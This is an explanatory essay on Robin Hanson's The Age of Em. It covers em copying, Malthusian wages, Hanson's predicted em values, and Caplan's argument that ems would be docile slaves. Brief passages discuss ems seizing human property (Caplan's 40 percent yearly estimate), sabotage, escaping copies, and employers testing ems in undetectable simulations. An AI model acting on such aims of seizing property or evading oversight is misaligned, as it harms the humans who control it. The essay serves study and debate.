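# The predicted psychology and values of emulated workers in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em

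## Brain emulations and the economy they would create

*The Age of Em* (2016) is a book by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, about a future economy in which computer models of human brains do nearly all the work. Hanson calls these models "ems", short for emulations. The book, which Hanson revised and enlarged in 2018, covers em cities, law, politics and romance, and predicts in detail what the workers would be like and what they would care about. Hanson expects them to be very able, devoted to their jobs, religious, loyal to their own copies and fairly happy on very low pay. Some critics expect docile slaves instead, and others fear that competition would strip away most of what people value in a human life. Hanson and these critics largely agree about the technology and how it would affect wages.

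### What an em is

To make an em, technicians would scan a particular human brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, then build a computer model that processes signals in the same way. According to *The Age of Em*, an em is good enough if it responds to what it sees and hears much as the scanned person (the "original") would have, so that people could talk with it and "convince it to do useful jobs."

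Emulating a brain would not require a theory of thought. In *If Uploads Come First*, an early essay that calls an em an "upload", Hanson (1994) compares the process to moving an old program onto a new computer. A programmer can rewrite the program, which requires understanding it, or make the new machine imitate the old one and run the program unchanged. Emulation takes the second route. It requires good models of small parts, such as synapses and single cells, but not an understanding of the brain's larger organization.

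Copying the whole brain also copies the person's psychology. An em remembers the original's childhood and has the same skills, mental habits and style. It can feel proud, ashamed, tired or eager, and can have friends, lovers and bosses. In a talk also titled *The Age of Em*, Hanson points out that someone would have to persuade a new em that it was an em, since its last memory would be of being human.

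Hanson declines to say whether an em would be conscious, and argues only that it would act as if it were. The economist Bryan Caplan, who debated the book with Hanson on Econlib (2016), doubts that Hanson is neutral. The book devotes little space to the lives of biological humans, and Caplan takes this as a sign that Hanson has already decided that ems are people. Whether ems are conscious matters a great deal for judging whether an em world would be good, but much less for predicting what ems would do, since those predictions are based on behavior.

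### What an em could do that a human cannot

The most important difference is that ems can be copied. An operator can load an em's current state onto spare hardware to produce a second em with exactly the same memories, skills and personality. The two then diverge as their experiences differ. Hanson calls all the ems descended from one original a clan. Copying makes training very cheap. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson imagines training one em as a lawyer and then making a billion good lawyers from it.

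Some copies, called "spurs", do one short task and then end or retire. In Hanson's calculation, an em who works eight hours and rests for sixteen needs hardware for twenty-four hours, while a copy who works eight hours and then ends needs it for eight, so each hour of the copy's work costs a third as much. Hanson expects most working ems at any moment to be spurs.

Ems can also run at different speeds, from perhaps a million times slower than a human to a million times faster, and over that range the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed. An em who retires to one percent of its working speed therefore pays one percent of its former running costs. Hanson guesses that a typical em would run about a thousand times faster than a human, and so would experience about a thousand years in one calendar year.

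Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save a backup copy at least every five minutes of experience, so an em who had an accident would lose a few minutes of memory. Copying also creates a new crime, since a thief who steals one copy of a mind can run it, torture it or put it to work.

Most ems would live and work in virtual reality. They would have simulated offices and spend their leisure in simulated places of great beauty, since good scenery costs very little compared with running a brain. Some ems would have robot bodies, which would be about two millimeters tall for an em at the typical speed.

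### Why wages would fall

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that when population can grow faster than output, wages fall towards the level that barely keeps workers alive. Industrial countries have escaped this because their economies have grown faster than their populations. Copying emulated workers would remove that protection, because factories could produce hardware for new workers as quickly as other machines, and each worker would arrive as a trained adult.

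Hanson's 1994 essay considers an em who works as a contract lawyer and has no strong feelings about whether more people like her should exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson supposes that she might well agree if she thought the copy would find its life "worth living". That depends on whether the copy's wages, plus the interest on any money it began with, would cover some minimum standard of living.

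Suppose now that contract lawyers earn well above this minimum. A lender can advance the price of the copy's hardware, and the copy can repay the loan from its wages and still afford an acceptable life. Say lawyers earn 100 a day, hardware and loan payments take 30, and our lawyer would accept a life with 10 left over. She will therefore agree to a copy at any wage above 40. The first copies find work and the wage slips to 99, but she would still agree to more copies, so the wage keeps falling until it reaches 40. Her feelings about copies may change where it stops, since she might enjoy the company and dislike the competition, but they are unlikely to keep the wage at 100.

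Other lawyers cannot prevent this by refusing to copy themselves. If nine in ten are repelled by the idea, copies of the rest can still fill the market. And if a rival would accept having 2 left over instead of 10, the wage drops to 32 and the rival's copies take over. Hanson concludes that "even a few such uploads" would bring pay close to the lowest wage any of them would accept, provided there were too many of them to conspire to keep wages up. Many lawyers would lose their jobs even as the number of lawyers rose, and a large share of those still practicing would be copies of one woman.

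The same pressure would spread to other trades. If some job paid more than an em's minimum plus the cost of learning the work, lenders would finance copies who intended to learn it. Rare talent would no longer earn high pay either, because the most gifted em is as easy to copy as any other. In a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson concludes that employers who now hire few lawyers and many janitors, because lawyers are expensive, would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

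Bill Woolsey, a reader who commented on Caplan's exchange with Hanson, objected that Malthus relied on sexual desire to drive population growth, whereas ems do not make copies as a by-product of pleasure. He asked why anyone would want so many of them. The lawyer's case mostly answers him, because nobody in it needs to want a large population. The lender wants interest, the employer wants cheap legal work, and the lawyer only has to agree. People who would agree may not be rare. One commenter in *Superintelligence 18*, a LessWrong discussion, thought it would be easy to find volunteers who asked for almost no assurances about what happened to their copies, starting with egoists who do not identify with them.

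Hanson acknowledges reasons why wages might fall more slowly or unevenly, though none of them would hold wages up for good. People learn most jobs from co-workers, so a labor market takes time to absorb newcomers. Early ems would lack good bodies, which would protect janitors' jobs for longer than programmers'. A large family of identical minds might also do badly in trades that depend on creativity.

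### How far wages would fall

In the io9 interview Hanson breaks the wage for a job into three parts, which one can write as

wage = h + T/n + p

Here h is the cost of renting and running the hardware, T is the cost of training an em for the job, n is the number of trained copies who share that cost, and p is the extra payoff needed to get two productive ems to compete for the work. With a million copies, even very expensive training adds little to each wage. The extra payoff p shrinks as more people enter the market, because each job is then more likely to have two nearly equal candidates.

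In the book's main estimate, Hanson puts almost all wages within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 people have become ems and 1,000 useful tweaks exist. A tweak is a small change to an emulated brain that alters mood, drive or ability without redesigning the mind. The estimate is loose and allows for wages noticeably above running costs.

One reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, argued that this room would vanish. Any em earning a surplus would face a copy willing to work for a cent less, because that copy might otherwise stop running, and the bidding would continue until the wage equaled the price of computing time. Hanson replied that somebody has to pay for training and marketing. Clans would do so in return for a contracted share of each member's wages, and the contract would bar members from accepting less than it allowed. Clans without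 such contracts would go bankrupt. This reply explains why clans would want a minimum wage better than it explains how they would maintain one, because once a clan has paid for the training, a member who breaks the contract can underbid all the others. Hanson's answer therefore depends on good enforcement and good security against runaway copies.

The economy would grow very fast. Today factories can make machines quickly but cannot make workers. Hanson calculates that if factories could make both, output might double every month or so. Biological humans could no longer earn wages, but they would begin the era owning the capital, and those with investments would become rich. Those without assets, insurance or charity could starve.

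Caplan puts the chance that the economy would double monthly at about one in a million, even if ems arrive, citing zoning, regulation and shortages of natural resources. Hanson answers that similar skepticism would have ruled out the jumps from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. The prediction of low wages does not depend on who is right. If zoning limited the supply of hardware, ems would bid up its rent, and their pay would still cover little more than that rent.

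### What "poor" means for an em

Hanson calls ems poor because they would have little left after paying for the computer hardware, energy, cooling, real estate and communication lines they need to exist. Most would work hard for half or more of their waking hours to earn a subsistence wage, which barely covers these expenses. They need not suffer hunger, sickness, pain or grime, because a virtual body has none of these unless someone adds them.

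This poverty is unusual, and the word may mislead. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), a review of the book, suggests that ems could as plausibly be described as rich people with high living expenses. That seems a fair description of their surroundings but fits their choices less well, since an em with no savings who loses its job has to find other work, slow down or stop. Cheaper hardware would not make ems less poor either. In the chapter *Variations*, Hanson expects median wages to fall together with subsistence wages as hardware gets cheaper, so that the gains go into running more ems.

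Hanson points out that almost all humans lived on near-subsistence incomes until a few hundred years ago, and that a billion people still do. Caplan finds this no comfort, because a middle-class parent would hardly feel better on hearing that their child will share the fate of most animals that ever lived. Hanson replied that he had offered the comparison as something to keep in mind and had not told anyone to stop worrying.

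### What the forecast assumes

The scenario requires cheap emulation, which requires fast parallel computers, detailed brain scans and accurate models of every type of brain cell. Hanson guessed that all three might be ready within about a century. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists now think a human emulation is likely a few decades away. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) says the obstacle now is mostly a lack of experimental data, and it marks $100 billion as the budget threshold for mapping the connections in one human brain.

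Hanson also assumes competitive markets and weak regulation of copying, partly because such a world is easier to analyze and partly because he expects cities with burdensome rules to lose ground to cities without them. A minimum wage, for example, would tempt employers to run hidden copies. His argument depends on this assumption more than on any other. Hanson says that under strict population control, a small number of ems could all be rich, each living off capital. He doubts that governments could manage it, since they would have to check what was running on every computer in the world.

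Hanson also assumes that brains remain poorly understood. An operator can switch an em on or off, copy it, erase it, or change its speed, but cannot combine one person's musical gift with another's patience. Apart from a limited set of tweaks, ems' minds work like those of the humans they were copied from, so he thinks existing research on humans applies to them.

Hanson's last assumption is that other forms of artificial intelligence will be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrive, so employers will still need human-like minds. Every forecast in the book depends on these assumptions, and AI has already advanced much faster than he assumed.

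## Hanson's portrait of the em worker and the reasoning behind it

Hanson expects the typical em to be a very able, contented person with rather old-fashioned values. In the book's chapter summaries, he describes ems as smarter, more conscientious, more agreeable and more extraverted than people today, and less neurotic, meaning less prone to worry and distress. More of them would be married and religious. They would work perhaps twelve hours of each day they experienced, and they would love their jobs. He also describes them as honest, patient, grateful, gritty, law-abiding and early-rising. Ems would care less than people do about sex and nature, and much less about the death of any one copy.

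Most ems would also be old by present standards, with fifty years to a few centuries of experience. Each would trust its clan more than people now trust their families or even an identical twin.

Hanson predicts that ems would defy authority when young and have more vivid characters than most people do now. Teams working at their limits would swear at and tease one another, as people in stressful jobs already do. He expects almost all ems to fall within or near the normal range of human variation. Their interest in art, sex or parenting might weaken, but they would be unlikely to lose any human capacity entirely. In the interview *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Andy Fitch asked Hanson whether copying might spread undesirable traits as well as useful ones. Hanson answered that humanity has many parts and that the em economy would emphasize some over others, but "they're all pretty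 human."

Hanson supports this portrait with three kinds of argument. Selection arguments concern which people employers would copy. Adaptation arguments concern how poverty and competition would change people's attitudes. The rest concern conditions that only copying makes possible, such as having thousands of other versions of oneself to consult.

### Selection

An employer who can copy anyone has little reason to copy an average worker. In his talk on the book, Hanson imagines employers choosing the few hundred most productive people out of seven to ten billion. The typical em would then be as exceptional as a Nobel Prize winner or an Olympic gold medalist is now.

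Social scientists know a good deal about how highly productive people differ from everyone else, and Hanson applies their findings directly to ems. Productive people tend to be smart, conscientious, married and religious, and many are workaholics. If religious people are more common among the most productive workers, even an employer who looks only at output will end up copying more of them. Hanson calls these predictions weak. They are weakest for the very top performers, because a pattern across a whole population may not hold among its few hundred best workers.

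Employers would also choose among versions of the same person. They would mostly run copies near their peak age for the job, which would come later for ems than for humans. Older people tend to be more agreeable, conscientious and trusting than the young, and they lie less and commit fewer crimes. Hanson therefore has two reasons to expect agreeable ems, productivity and age. If an em became depressed or lovesick, its operators could go back to a version saved before the trouble began.

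Employers would also select some less attractive traits. Fitch compared the process to animal breeding, in which the most profitable specimen may be duller and more passive than its wild relatives. Hanson largely accepted the comparison. He thinks that humans have been domesticating themselves since farming began, and that large organizations now reward people who did what they were told all through school. He expects ems to go further in this direction, becoming better at finding a place in an organization, less able to work alone, and probably less creative.

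### How poverty would change attitudes

Hanson uses selection to explain which people would become ems. He also thinks living as an em would change their values, a prediction he bases on a theory about the move from foraging to farming.

Foragers lived in bands of about twenty to fifty people. They shared food, settled disputes by discussion and disapproved of anyone who bragged or gave orders. Farming required nearly the opposite way of life, with long hours of tedious work, private property, marriage, war and obedience to superiors. Hanson argues that none of this felt natural, and that farming societies got people to accept it through strong pressure to conform and religions whose gods punished wrongdoers. These threats worked because farmers were poor, and a family with little to spare could die if its neighbors turned against it.

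Industry made people rich enough to worry less about such threats, and Hanson thinks they have been drifting back to forager habits ever since. He uses this drift to explain the spread of democracy, the decline of slavery, smaller families and the growth of leisure. In *Our Past*, a collection of his blog posts, he links the theory to the World Values Survey, which compares attitudes across many countries. People in poor countries tend to put more weight on what Hanson calls farmer values, such as hard work, order, religion and respect for authority. People in rich countries lean towards forager values, such as equality, leisure, variety and decision by consensus. Hanson sees the same division between conservatives and liberals within a country.

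Ems would be poor again, and their way of life would be even stranger to a forager than farming was. They would have to adapt to bosses whose minds run faster than theirs and to copies that last only an afternoon. Hanson expects em societies to revive farming-era pressures because they would be useful, and ems to yield because they would be too poor to resist. Sex would be an exception because ems would not need it to reproduce. Their societies could leave it to individual choice, and attitudes to it would stay closer to those of foragers.

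People in rich countries today keep some farmer habits where their income depends on them. Most accept being ranked and given orders at work, though they would resent it anywhere else. This fits Hanson's theory that people keep unnatural habits as long as they need them to make a living.

Hanson thus has two reasons to expect religious ems, selection and poverty, and either could hold even if the other failed. If selection were the only cause, ems would be religious because their originals were, and nobody would need to convert. Poverty, if it also mattered, would draw even a clan descended from an atheist toward religion over time.

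Hanson's arguments about openness to new experience conflict. He expects ems to be more open because they would be older, but he also expects them to value variety and travel less because they would be poorer. In one of the posts in *Our Past*, he also associates openness with the political left, whose attitudes he traces to foragers. He does not say which effect would be larger.

### The dreamtime

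On this theory, today's rich countries are the ones with unusual values. Hanson calls the present era a "dreamtime", borrowing a word for the age of creation in Aboriginal Australian belief. He means that people in rich industrial societies act on unusually maladaptive beliefs and values, and that this cannot last.

Hanson calls people's behavior maladaptive if it leaves them with fewer descendants in the long run than they could have had, and he calls a culture maladaptive if it does little to spread itself. He does not mean that such behavior is wrong, and he accepts that adaptive behavior can be bad for the world.

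Hanson's main example of maladaptive behavior is the birth rate. In farming societies richer people had more children, whereas today they have fewer. He offers several explanations for maladaptive behavior in general. The world now changes faster than genes or cultures can adjust. Wealth protects people from the results of their mistakes. Modern food, drugs, television and advertising exploit tastes that evolved when such things were scarce. People also spend heavily on art, politics, schooling and medicine, partly to impress others, as their ancestors did in good times. The birth rate is by far the strongest of these examples because it is easy to measure. Whether art or politics is maladaptive depends on Hanson's account of why people engage in them, which is harder to test.

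Hanson thinks the dreamtime must end for two reasons. First, growth cannot continue indefinitely. If income doubled only once a century for a million years, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000, while the galaxy contains only about 10^70 atoms. Second, groups that have large families will make up more and more of the population unless a very strong government prevents it. Hanson cites the Hutterites, a religious community in North America who averaged nine children per family for a century. This process would take many generations among humans, but copying would make it far quicker, so Hanson expects the em era to begin the return to adaptive behavior.

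Hanson later criticized his original 2009 dreamtime essay. In *dreamtime drift*, a post from shortly before the essay's fifteenth anniversary, he says he focused too much on people's delusions. He had noticed that cultures now vary less and face weaker selection, but had missed how quickly they change from within. He also admits that he gave little thought to how hard and painful a return to adaptive behavior might be. This matters for his portrait of ems because he describes them after they have settled into their new values and says much less about how they would get there.

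### What copying would add

Some of an em's attitudes would come from situations that no human has faced. An em with a million copies could get advice from its clan of copies, who would share its memories and temperament and could draw on their collective experience. Hanson expects clans to become the groups that ems trust most, and to handle much of their finance, law and politics. He is less sure how ems would feel about meeting their copies, and told Fitch that he had "really struggled with" the question. Clans might keep members apart to prevent rivalry, and advise them through a voice in the ear.

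Ems would also know much more about their own futures. After perhaps a century of work, an em's mind would become too inflexible to compete, and a slightly younger version would take over. An em could therefore look at older copies in the same job to learn where it would live, whom it would marry and whether the marriage would last. This might not always be comforting, since, as Fitch pointed out, when one couple divorced, every copy of that couple might start to worry.

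Copying would change what ems remember as well. Hanson describes an em plumber who recalls working only two hours a day for the last twenty years. Each morning the plumber splits into a thousand copies, each copy does a two-hour job, and only one continues to the next day. Counting all the copies, the plumber works more than 99 percent of the time, yet remembers a life of leisure. When an audience member doubted that ems could miss something so obvious, Hanson said they would know the truth if asked but would not dwell on it, much as people now avoid dwelling on the less pleasant side of going to work.

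Hanson compares the copies that end after two hours to someone at a party who has taken a drug that will erase all memory of the evening. Late that night, this person could panic at the thought of dying before morning, or could think of tomorrow's self as the same person with a gap in memory. Hanson predicts that ems would take the calmer view, because ems who held it would get along better and competition would favor them. He does not claim that the view is philosophically correct.

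Finally, most ems would remember agreeing to the purpose they were created for. Hanson thinks this would make them more grateful to exist than people are, and more willing to accept their place in the world.

The table shows which arguments support each of the main traits.

| Trait | Selection | Poverty and competition | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart, gritty | Productive people tend to be | | |
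| Conscientious, agreeable, less neurotic | Productive people and older people tend to be | | |
| Work-oriented | Top performers are often workaholics | Ems must work to pay for hardware | |
| Married | Linked to productivity | Farmer values favor marriage | Older copies show which matches last |
| Religious | Linked to productivity | Pressure to conform returns | |
| Respectful of hierarchy | Organizations reward it | Farmer values return | |
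| Trusting of the clan | | | Members share memories and temperament |
| Calm about a copy's end | Ems who mind lose out | | Other copies carry on |
| Happy | Productive people tend to be happier | | Remembered leisure, consent to being created |

Hanson told Fitch that he almost never combines several details to derive another. Readers who reject his history of farming, for example, lose one reason to expect religious or deferential ems but can still accept most of his other predictions about them.

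### From the 1994 essay to the revised book

Hanson's earliest version of the argument, in a 1994 essay, was mostly about evolution. He reasoned that if children inherit their parents' values, over enough generations a species should come to hold whatever values make its population grow fastest. Among humans this happens too slowly to matter much. Wealth has been rising for only a few centuries, or about a dozen generations, and children pick up many of their values from people other than their parents.

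Copying would remove both obstacles, because ems could reproduce very quickly and each copy would start with exactly the same values. As wages fell, the ems who kept making copies would be capable people who were willing to work for little and valued life "even when life is hard." Lenders would speed this up by seeking them out, since their copies would be the most likely to repay a loan. Hanson also thought that someone might use drugs or even torture to alter values, rerunning the experiment from the same starting point until it worked. He did not recommend this, and suspected that people already vary enough to make it unnecessary.

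He did not expect ems to evolve a simple urge to multiply. Those who were shy about copying would fall behind, but those who copied themselves for the pleasure of it would run short of money and fall behind later. The most successful ems would be those whose choices earned their line of copies the highest financial return over the long term. In a footnote Hanson added that evolution should favor valuing short-run returns roughly by their logarithm. The reason is that returns compound. If a line of copies starts with wealth W and multiplies it by r₁, r₂ and so on in successive periods, it ends with

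W × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Suppose a gamble triples the stake half the time and otherwise loses everything. It returns 1.5 times the stake on average, but a line of copies that repeatedly bets all its wealth this way will almost certainly end with nothing. If a bet risks only one copy, however, the others survive when it fails. So Hanson expected ems to become relaxed about losing a copy, and compared the loss to forgetting a party after drinking too much.

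Much of the later portrait is missing from the essay, in which Hanson did not predict that ems would be religious, married or agreeable. He thought that some families of copies might be very loyal and that others "might fight constantly." He suggested that a member of a million-copy family might try to develop different values from the rest, because identical twins who live together differ more than twins raised apart.

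Hanson added farmer values to his portrait of ems in October 2010, in a post that appears in *Our Past*. He argued that farming societies had found ways to make people do unnatural things quickly, and that ems could reuse those methods. Religious ems, for instance, might more easily accept being deleted and replaced by a more efficient version. He proposed "Onward Christian robots" as their motto.

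In the 2016 book, Hanson combined these ideas with research on the personalities of productive people and made the trusted clan a firm prediction. In 1994 he had stressed people's willingness to accept a hard life for low pay, but in the book he puts more weight on exceptional ability. This shift partly explains why the later portrait is more cheerful, since very productive people tend to like their work.

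The 2018 revision changed less. In its preface, which Hanson posted as *Age of Em Paperback*, he counts 18 percent more words and 42 percent more citations, and lists new sections, including one on slavery and one called "Anthropomorphize". He announces no change to his view of what ems would be like.

### Judging the em world from within

Hanson refuses to say whether he would welcome this world. He explains in the preface that critics could use his verdict to dismiss the forecast as biased, and that audiences at more than 100 talks had always raised the question of values without his help. But he asks readers to consider the em world from its residents' point of view before condemning it.

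One reason is that first impressions of an unfamiliar society are unreliable. Hanson suggests that a visitor from a thousand years ago would love or hate the present world depending on the first few facts they heard about it. Likewise, a reader who first learns about the ems' beautiful surroundings, the absence of pain and the vast number of ems who find their lives worth living will form a different opinion from one who first learns about the subsistence wages, short-lived copies, rigid classes and less democracy.

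Hanson's other reason concerns which values should decide the matter. In his blog post *On Disowning Descendants*, he considers parents who want to disown a child for refusing to fight in a war or for working for a cigarette company. He thinks they should first ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is one of their core values, or just an opinion they picked up and could revise. He wants readers to ask the same about their dislike of em religion or em hierarchy. Talking to Fitch, he added the example of farmers just before the industrial revolution. Those who thought of their descendants as farmers by nature could foresee only decline, while those who could imagine their children in a city had something to hope for.

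Hanson claims that most ems would think it good to be an em, but his own account of selection makes this weaker evidence that their lives would be good. Competition would remove ems who found their lives unbearable, so those who remained would tend to approve of their world even if conditions were grim. Hanson makes a similar point about subsistence farmers a thousand years ago. Those who gave up did not last long, and the rest found a way to get along. Considering the ems' point of view is more useful for correcting readers' mistakes about what em life would be like. For example, Hanson expects an em copied for a two-hour plumbing job to think about the plumbing rather than dread death.

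## Caplan's case that ems would be docile slaves, and Hanson's reply

Hanson infers what ems would be like largely from what human workers are like. Bryan Caplan, his colleague at George Mason, thinks Hanson's own premises undermine this method. In a 2016 review, Caplan asked why employers who could copy anyone, and would copy only a few hundred people, would not pick the most "robot-like" ones, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". Such ems would be docile, obeying without complaint, initiative or aims of their own. Caplan considers it "silly" to discuss the love lives or religion of such workers.

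The review made ten criticisms, including one about whether poor people are more conservative. The choice of originals matters most for em psychology. Caplan later said the entire analysis "hinges on which people get emulated."

### Caplan's argument

Hanson at first took Caplan to mean that all ems would be slaves with no personality. Caplan replied with a weaker claim, that a large majority would probably be "effectively slaves with little human personality".

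Caplan expects most people to feel little sympathy for ems, because human empathy evolved to help humans cooperate with one another, and he expects the law to follow their feelings. The humans who made the first ems would decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. Without moral or legal barriers, these humans would act out of self-interest and could choose to enslave the ems.

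Caplan thinks that whether slavery is profitable depends on what owners know about their workers. An owner who uses threats has to set a standard, and if he does not know what his slaves can do, he may set it far too high. Caplan points out that an owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill nine slaves in ten. He thinks this is why slave owners in the past often offered rewards as well. Copying would solve this problem. An owner could make a few dozen copies of an em, tell them that their lives depended on their output, and see what they achieved. He could then hold every later copy to that standard under threat of torture.

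Docile slaves would be cheaper still, because their owners would spend nothing on frightening them. In *Robin's Turing Test*, Caplan recalls that slave owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" to make them obedient. An owner of ems could start with an obedient person instead. Caplan sees no reason for this slavery to end, since better treatment would cost more as the number of ems grew, and docile ems would not organize a revolt.

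Docility would also make humans safer. Caplan supposes that each generation of human-like ems has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property. If about a hundred em generations pass in a calendar year, the chance of a seizure that year is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 40 percent. Humans as a group would therefore have reason to prefer docile ems even if they were less productive. An individual owner would have less reason, because he would keep all the profit from more ambitious ems but share the danger with everyone else.

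Caplan does not believe ems would be conscious, so he considers this an excellent future in which humans are rich and nobody suffers. His forecast of how owners would behave does not depend on that belief.

### Would people sympathize with ems?

In 2017, Hanson and Caplan argued about a 2007 survey in which Gray, Gray and Wegner asked people to rate the minds of thirteen characters. One scale, "experience", measured how much people thought each character could feel. Caplan (2017) pointed out that a robot scored close to zero on it, lower than a dead body. Hanson thought people had assumed this robot lacked pain, desire and personality. He offered to bet $10,000 that people would want to avoid hurting robots that acted like humans, such as those in *Westworld*.

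Caplan (2017) declined, partly because survey answers may predict little about behavior. For example, most people who endorse vegetarianism still eat meat. He preferred to bet that no country with more than ten million people would let an AI quit its job. He was also willing to bet up to $500 that an em would score below 0.6 on the experience scale, on which a fetus scores about 0.5. They never agreed on terms.

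Later surveys give Hanson some support. *Mind the robot!* applied the same scales to 24 characters, including famous fictional robots. People rated the robots far below humans overall, but some much higher than others. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) asked about eleven kinds of AI. Respondents felt the most moral concern for exact digital copies of human brains (average score 3.43) and the least for video game characters (2.46), although Caplan had predicted that people would treat ems much like video game characters.

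Ems might also be good at winning sympathy. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) asked 1,163 people to judge how wrong it would be to harm various AIs. A human-like physical body and traits such as showing emotion and cooperating made the most difference. Most ems would lack the body but have the other traits. They could also argue for themselves. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) describes an experiment by Allen and Caviola in which a short conversation with a chatbot prompted to defend "digital humans" made people more concerned about them.

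Caplan's first premise therefore looks too strong as a claim about what people would say. But none of these studies measured what people would give up for an em. Freeing an em would cost its owner money, and many slave owners kept their slaves despite knowing they were human.

### The first volunteers

Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so he concludes in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first people scanned must either have expected decent treatment or have died against their will. He imagines them as well-paid people at the peak of their careers, living in a world that forbids slavery, who would not volunteer to become slaves.

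This makes it unlikely that the em economy would begin with slavery, but it offers less protection later. The terms a volunteer negotiates matter only while courts enforce them, and Hanson admits that attitudes to slavery could change. He also accepts that, if the law allowed slavery, one productive enslaved em could be copied to fill a whole sector. A mind thief might supply that em. Hanson therefore thinks the important issue is whether owners would get more useful work out of slaves than out of free ems.

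### The oarsman parable

In *Oarsman Pay Parable*, Hanson explains his doubts about pain with the example of an ancient galley. The oarsmen would rather not row hard. If the boss can see each of them, he can whip anyone who slackens, or pay them all and fine the slackers. He doesn't need to watch all the time if the penalty is large enough.

If the boss can see only how fast the ship is moving, he has to punish the whole crew or nobody. He could let the oarsmen punish one another, but they would also use that power for their own purposes. If he can see only how long the voyage takes, his task is harder still, because many things besides rowing affect the arrival time. An oarsman then has little reason to row hard, since his effort hardly changes his chance of being whipped.

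One can write this as a condition. Let c be the cost to the oarsman of rowing hard, P the harm the punishment would do him, and q₀ and q₁ his chances of punishment if he slacks or rows hard. He will row hard only if

(q₀ − q₁) × P > c

When the boss sees everything, q₀ − q₁ is close to 1 and a mild punishment is enough. If one man's effort lowers the chance of a late arrival only from 50 to 49 percent, the punishment must be more than a hundred times as bad as the rowing. The boss will also whip hard-working crews about half the time. As Caplan says, torture makes P larger, but it does not help the boss tell who worked.

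Workers also know things that their boss does not. If the boss cannot tell how hard each man can row, he has to allow most of them some slack. If the captain must judge the weather, the risk of pirates or how long to wait for cargo, the owner has to reward good judgment. Economists call what workers gain from such private knowledge an "information rent". Resentful workers can also do damage that is hard to detect, and people under threat of pain think less clearly. All these problems are worse in complex jobs, which Hanson expects most em jobs to be.

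Hanson uses the parable to answer Caplan's plan for testing copies. An owner would learn an em's general ability from the test, but not whether it had made the right decision about a particular customer. Copies would also diverge as they trained and worked.

This is a good answer for galley owners, but em employers in Hanson's book have tools that no galley owner had. According to the book's chapter summaries, ems could read the surface of one another's minds, and would agree to spend time in simulations that they could not tell from reality. An em tempted to sabotage its work might suspect a test, and Hanson expects such suspicions to make ems especially loyal. An employer could also give several copies the same task and compare their decisions, though this would require extra hardware. Hanson also predicts more punishment at work than today. Em employers would still be ignorant of some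 things, but they would know more than the parable suggests.

One reader of Hanson's post wondered why anyone would use torture when hiring and firing cost almost nothing. An owner could copy whichever em did the job best. This is a strong objection to the idea that owners would routinely use pain, although they might still choose slaves, or docile ems.

### What an owner would gain

Owning a worker is profitable only if the worker produces more than the owner spends on them. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson quotes the economist Paul Krugman on serfdom, which faded in crowded medieval Europe, where free labor was cheap. It grew in Russia from the sixteenth century, when new land made labor scarce and landowners wanted to stop peasants from bargaining for more. Hanson applies the same reasoning to ems. If an em costs $10 a year to run, many people will be tempted to run hidden slaves when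 free ems earn $100, but few will be when free ems earn little more than $10.

The owner's gain from enslaving an em, compared with hiring a free one, is roughly

(w − s) + d − g

where w is a free em's wage, s is the cost of running the em, d is the value of any extra work that coercion produces, and g is the cost of guarding and monitoring. Competition among ems would shrink w − s. A reader of Hanson's blog observed that if wages were only 0.1 percent above running costs, monitoring that cost 0.1 percent would use up the whole surplus. Slavery would then pay only if coercion made ems more productive, which is exactly what the oarsman parable disputes.

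The surplus could be larger, however. At the top of Hanson's estimated wage range, a free em would earn four times what it cost to run. Some of the difference would pay for training, which a slave owner would also have to fund, but the rest would be an incentive to enslave ems. That incentive would be strongest at the beginning, before wages had fallen. Until then, ems would depend for protection on the law and on the bargaining power of the first volunteers.

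### Evidence from slavery and forced labor

Caplan told Hanson to read the literature on slavery, and Hanson responded with a survey. In *The Future of Slavery*, he treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate property rights that an owner can combine in different ways. Under full control, the slave decides almost nothing and works under threat of pain, as in mines, galleys and cotton fields. Under mixed control, which was more common for household slaves and complex jobs, slaves make many decisions, rarely suffer pain, and keep some income, which they may use to buy their freedom. An owner can also turn slavery into a debt that the worker pays off while living freely, or sell the rights back to the worker and the worker's friends.

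Hanson concludes that full control of workers suits simple work. He thinks it has become less useful in modern economies because jobs are more complex, credit is better and workers have more opportunities for sabotage, although easier monitoring makes it more useful. He expects some em slavery in unusual parts of the economy, but thinks debt would serve most employers as well as slavery would. An em who ran short of money could also run more slowly and remain free.

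The survey contained errors. Hanson had written that slaves made up about 10 percent of the population of the US South. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) replied that the figure ranged from at least 25 percent in Tennessee to 57 percent in South Carolina. Hanson had also written that white men fathered only 1 to 2 percent of slave babies. Bradley Hansen agreed that some estimates were that low, but cited interviews in which up to 10 percent of former slaves said their father was white. He added that historians do not regard indentured servitude as equivalent to slavery, and that well-developed credit markets helped Southerners buy slaves.

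Two of these corrections affect the argument about ems. A nineteenth-century market economy enslaved a much larger share of its people than Hanson had believed. Good credit also helped slavery expand there, so it is a doubtful reason to expect slavery to decline.

Scholars still disagree about how much pain raised output on American plantations. The historian Edward Baptist argued in *The Half Has Never Been Told* that cotton planters raised productivity by calibrating torture. The economic historians Olmstead and Rhode attribute the gains to better varieties of cotton, and the blogger pseudoerasmus (2015) agrees with them in *The Baptist Question Redux*. Baptist has replied that Southern farm productivity fell after the Civil War although the seeds had not changed. Murray (2015), introducing four critical essays on Baptist's book for an economic history journal, noted that historians of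 this school rely on anecdotes where economists would use regressions.

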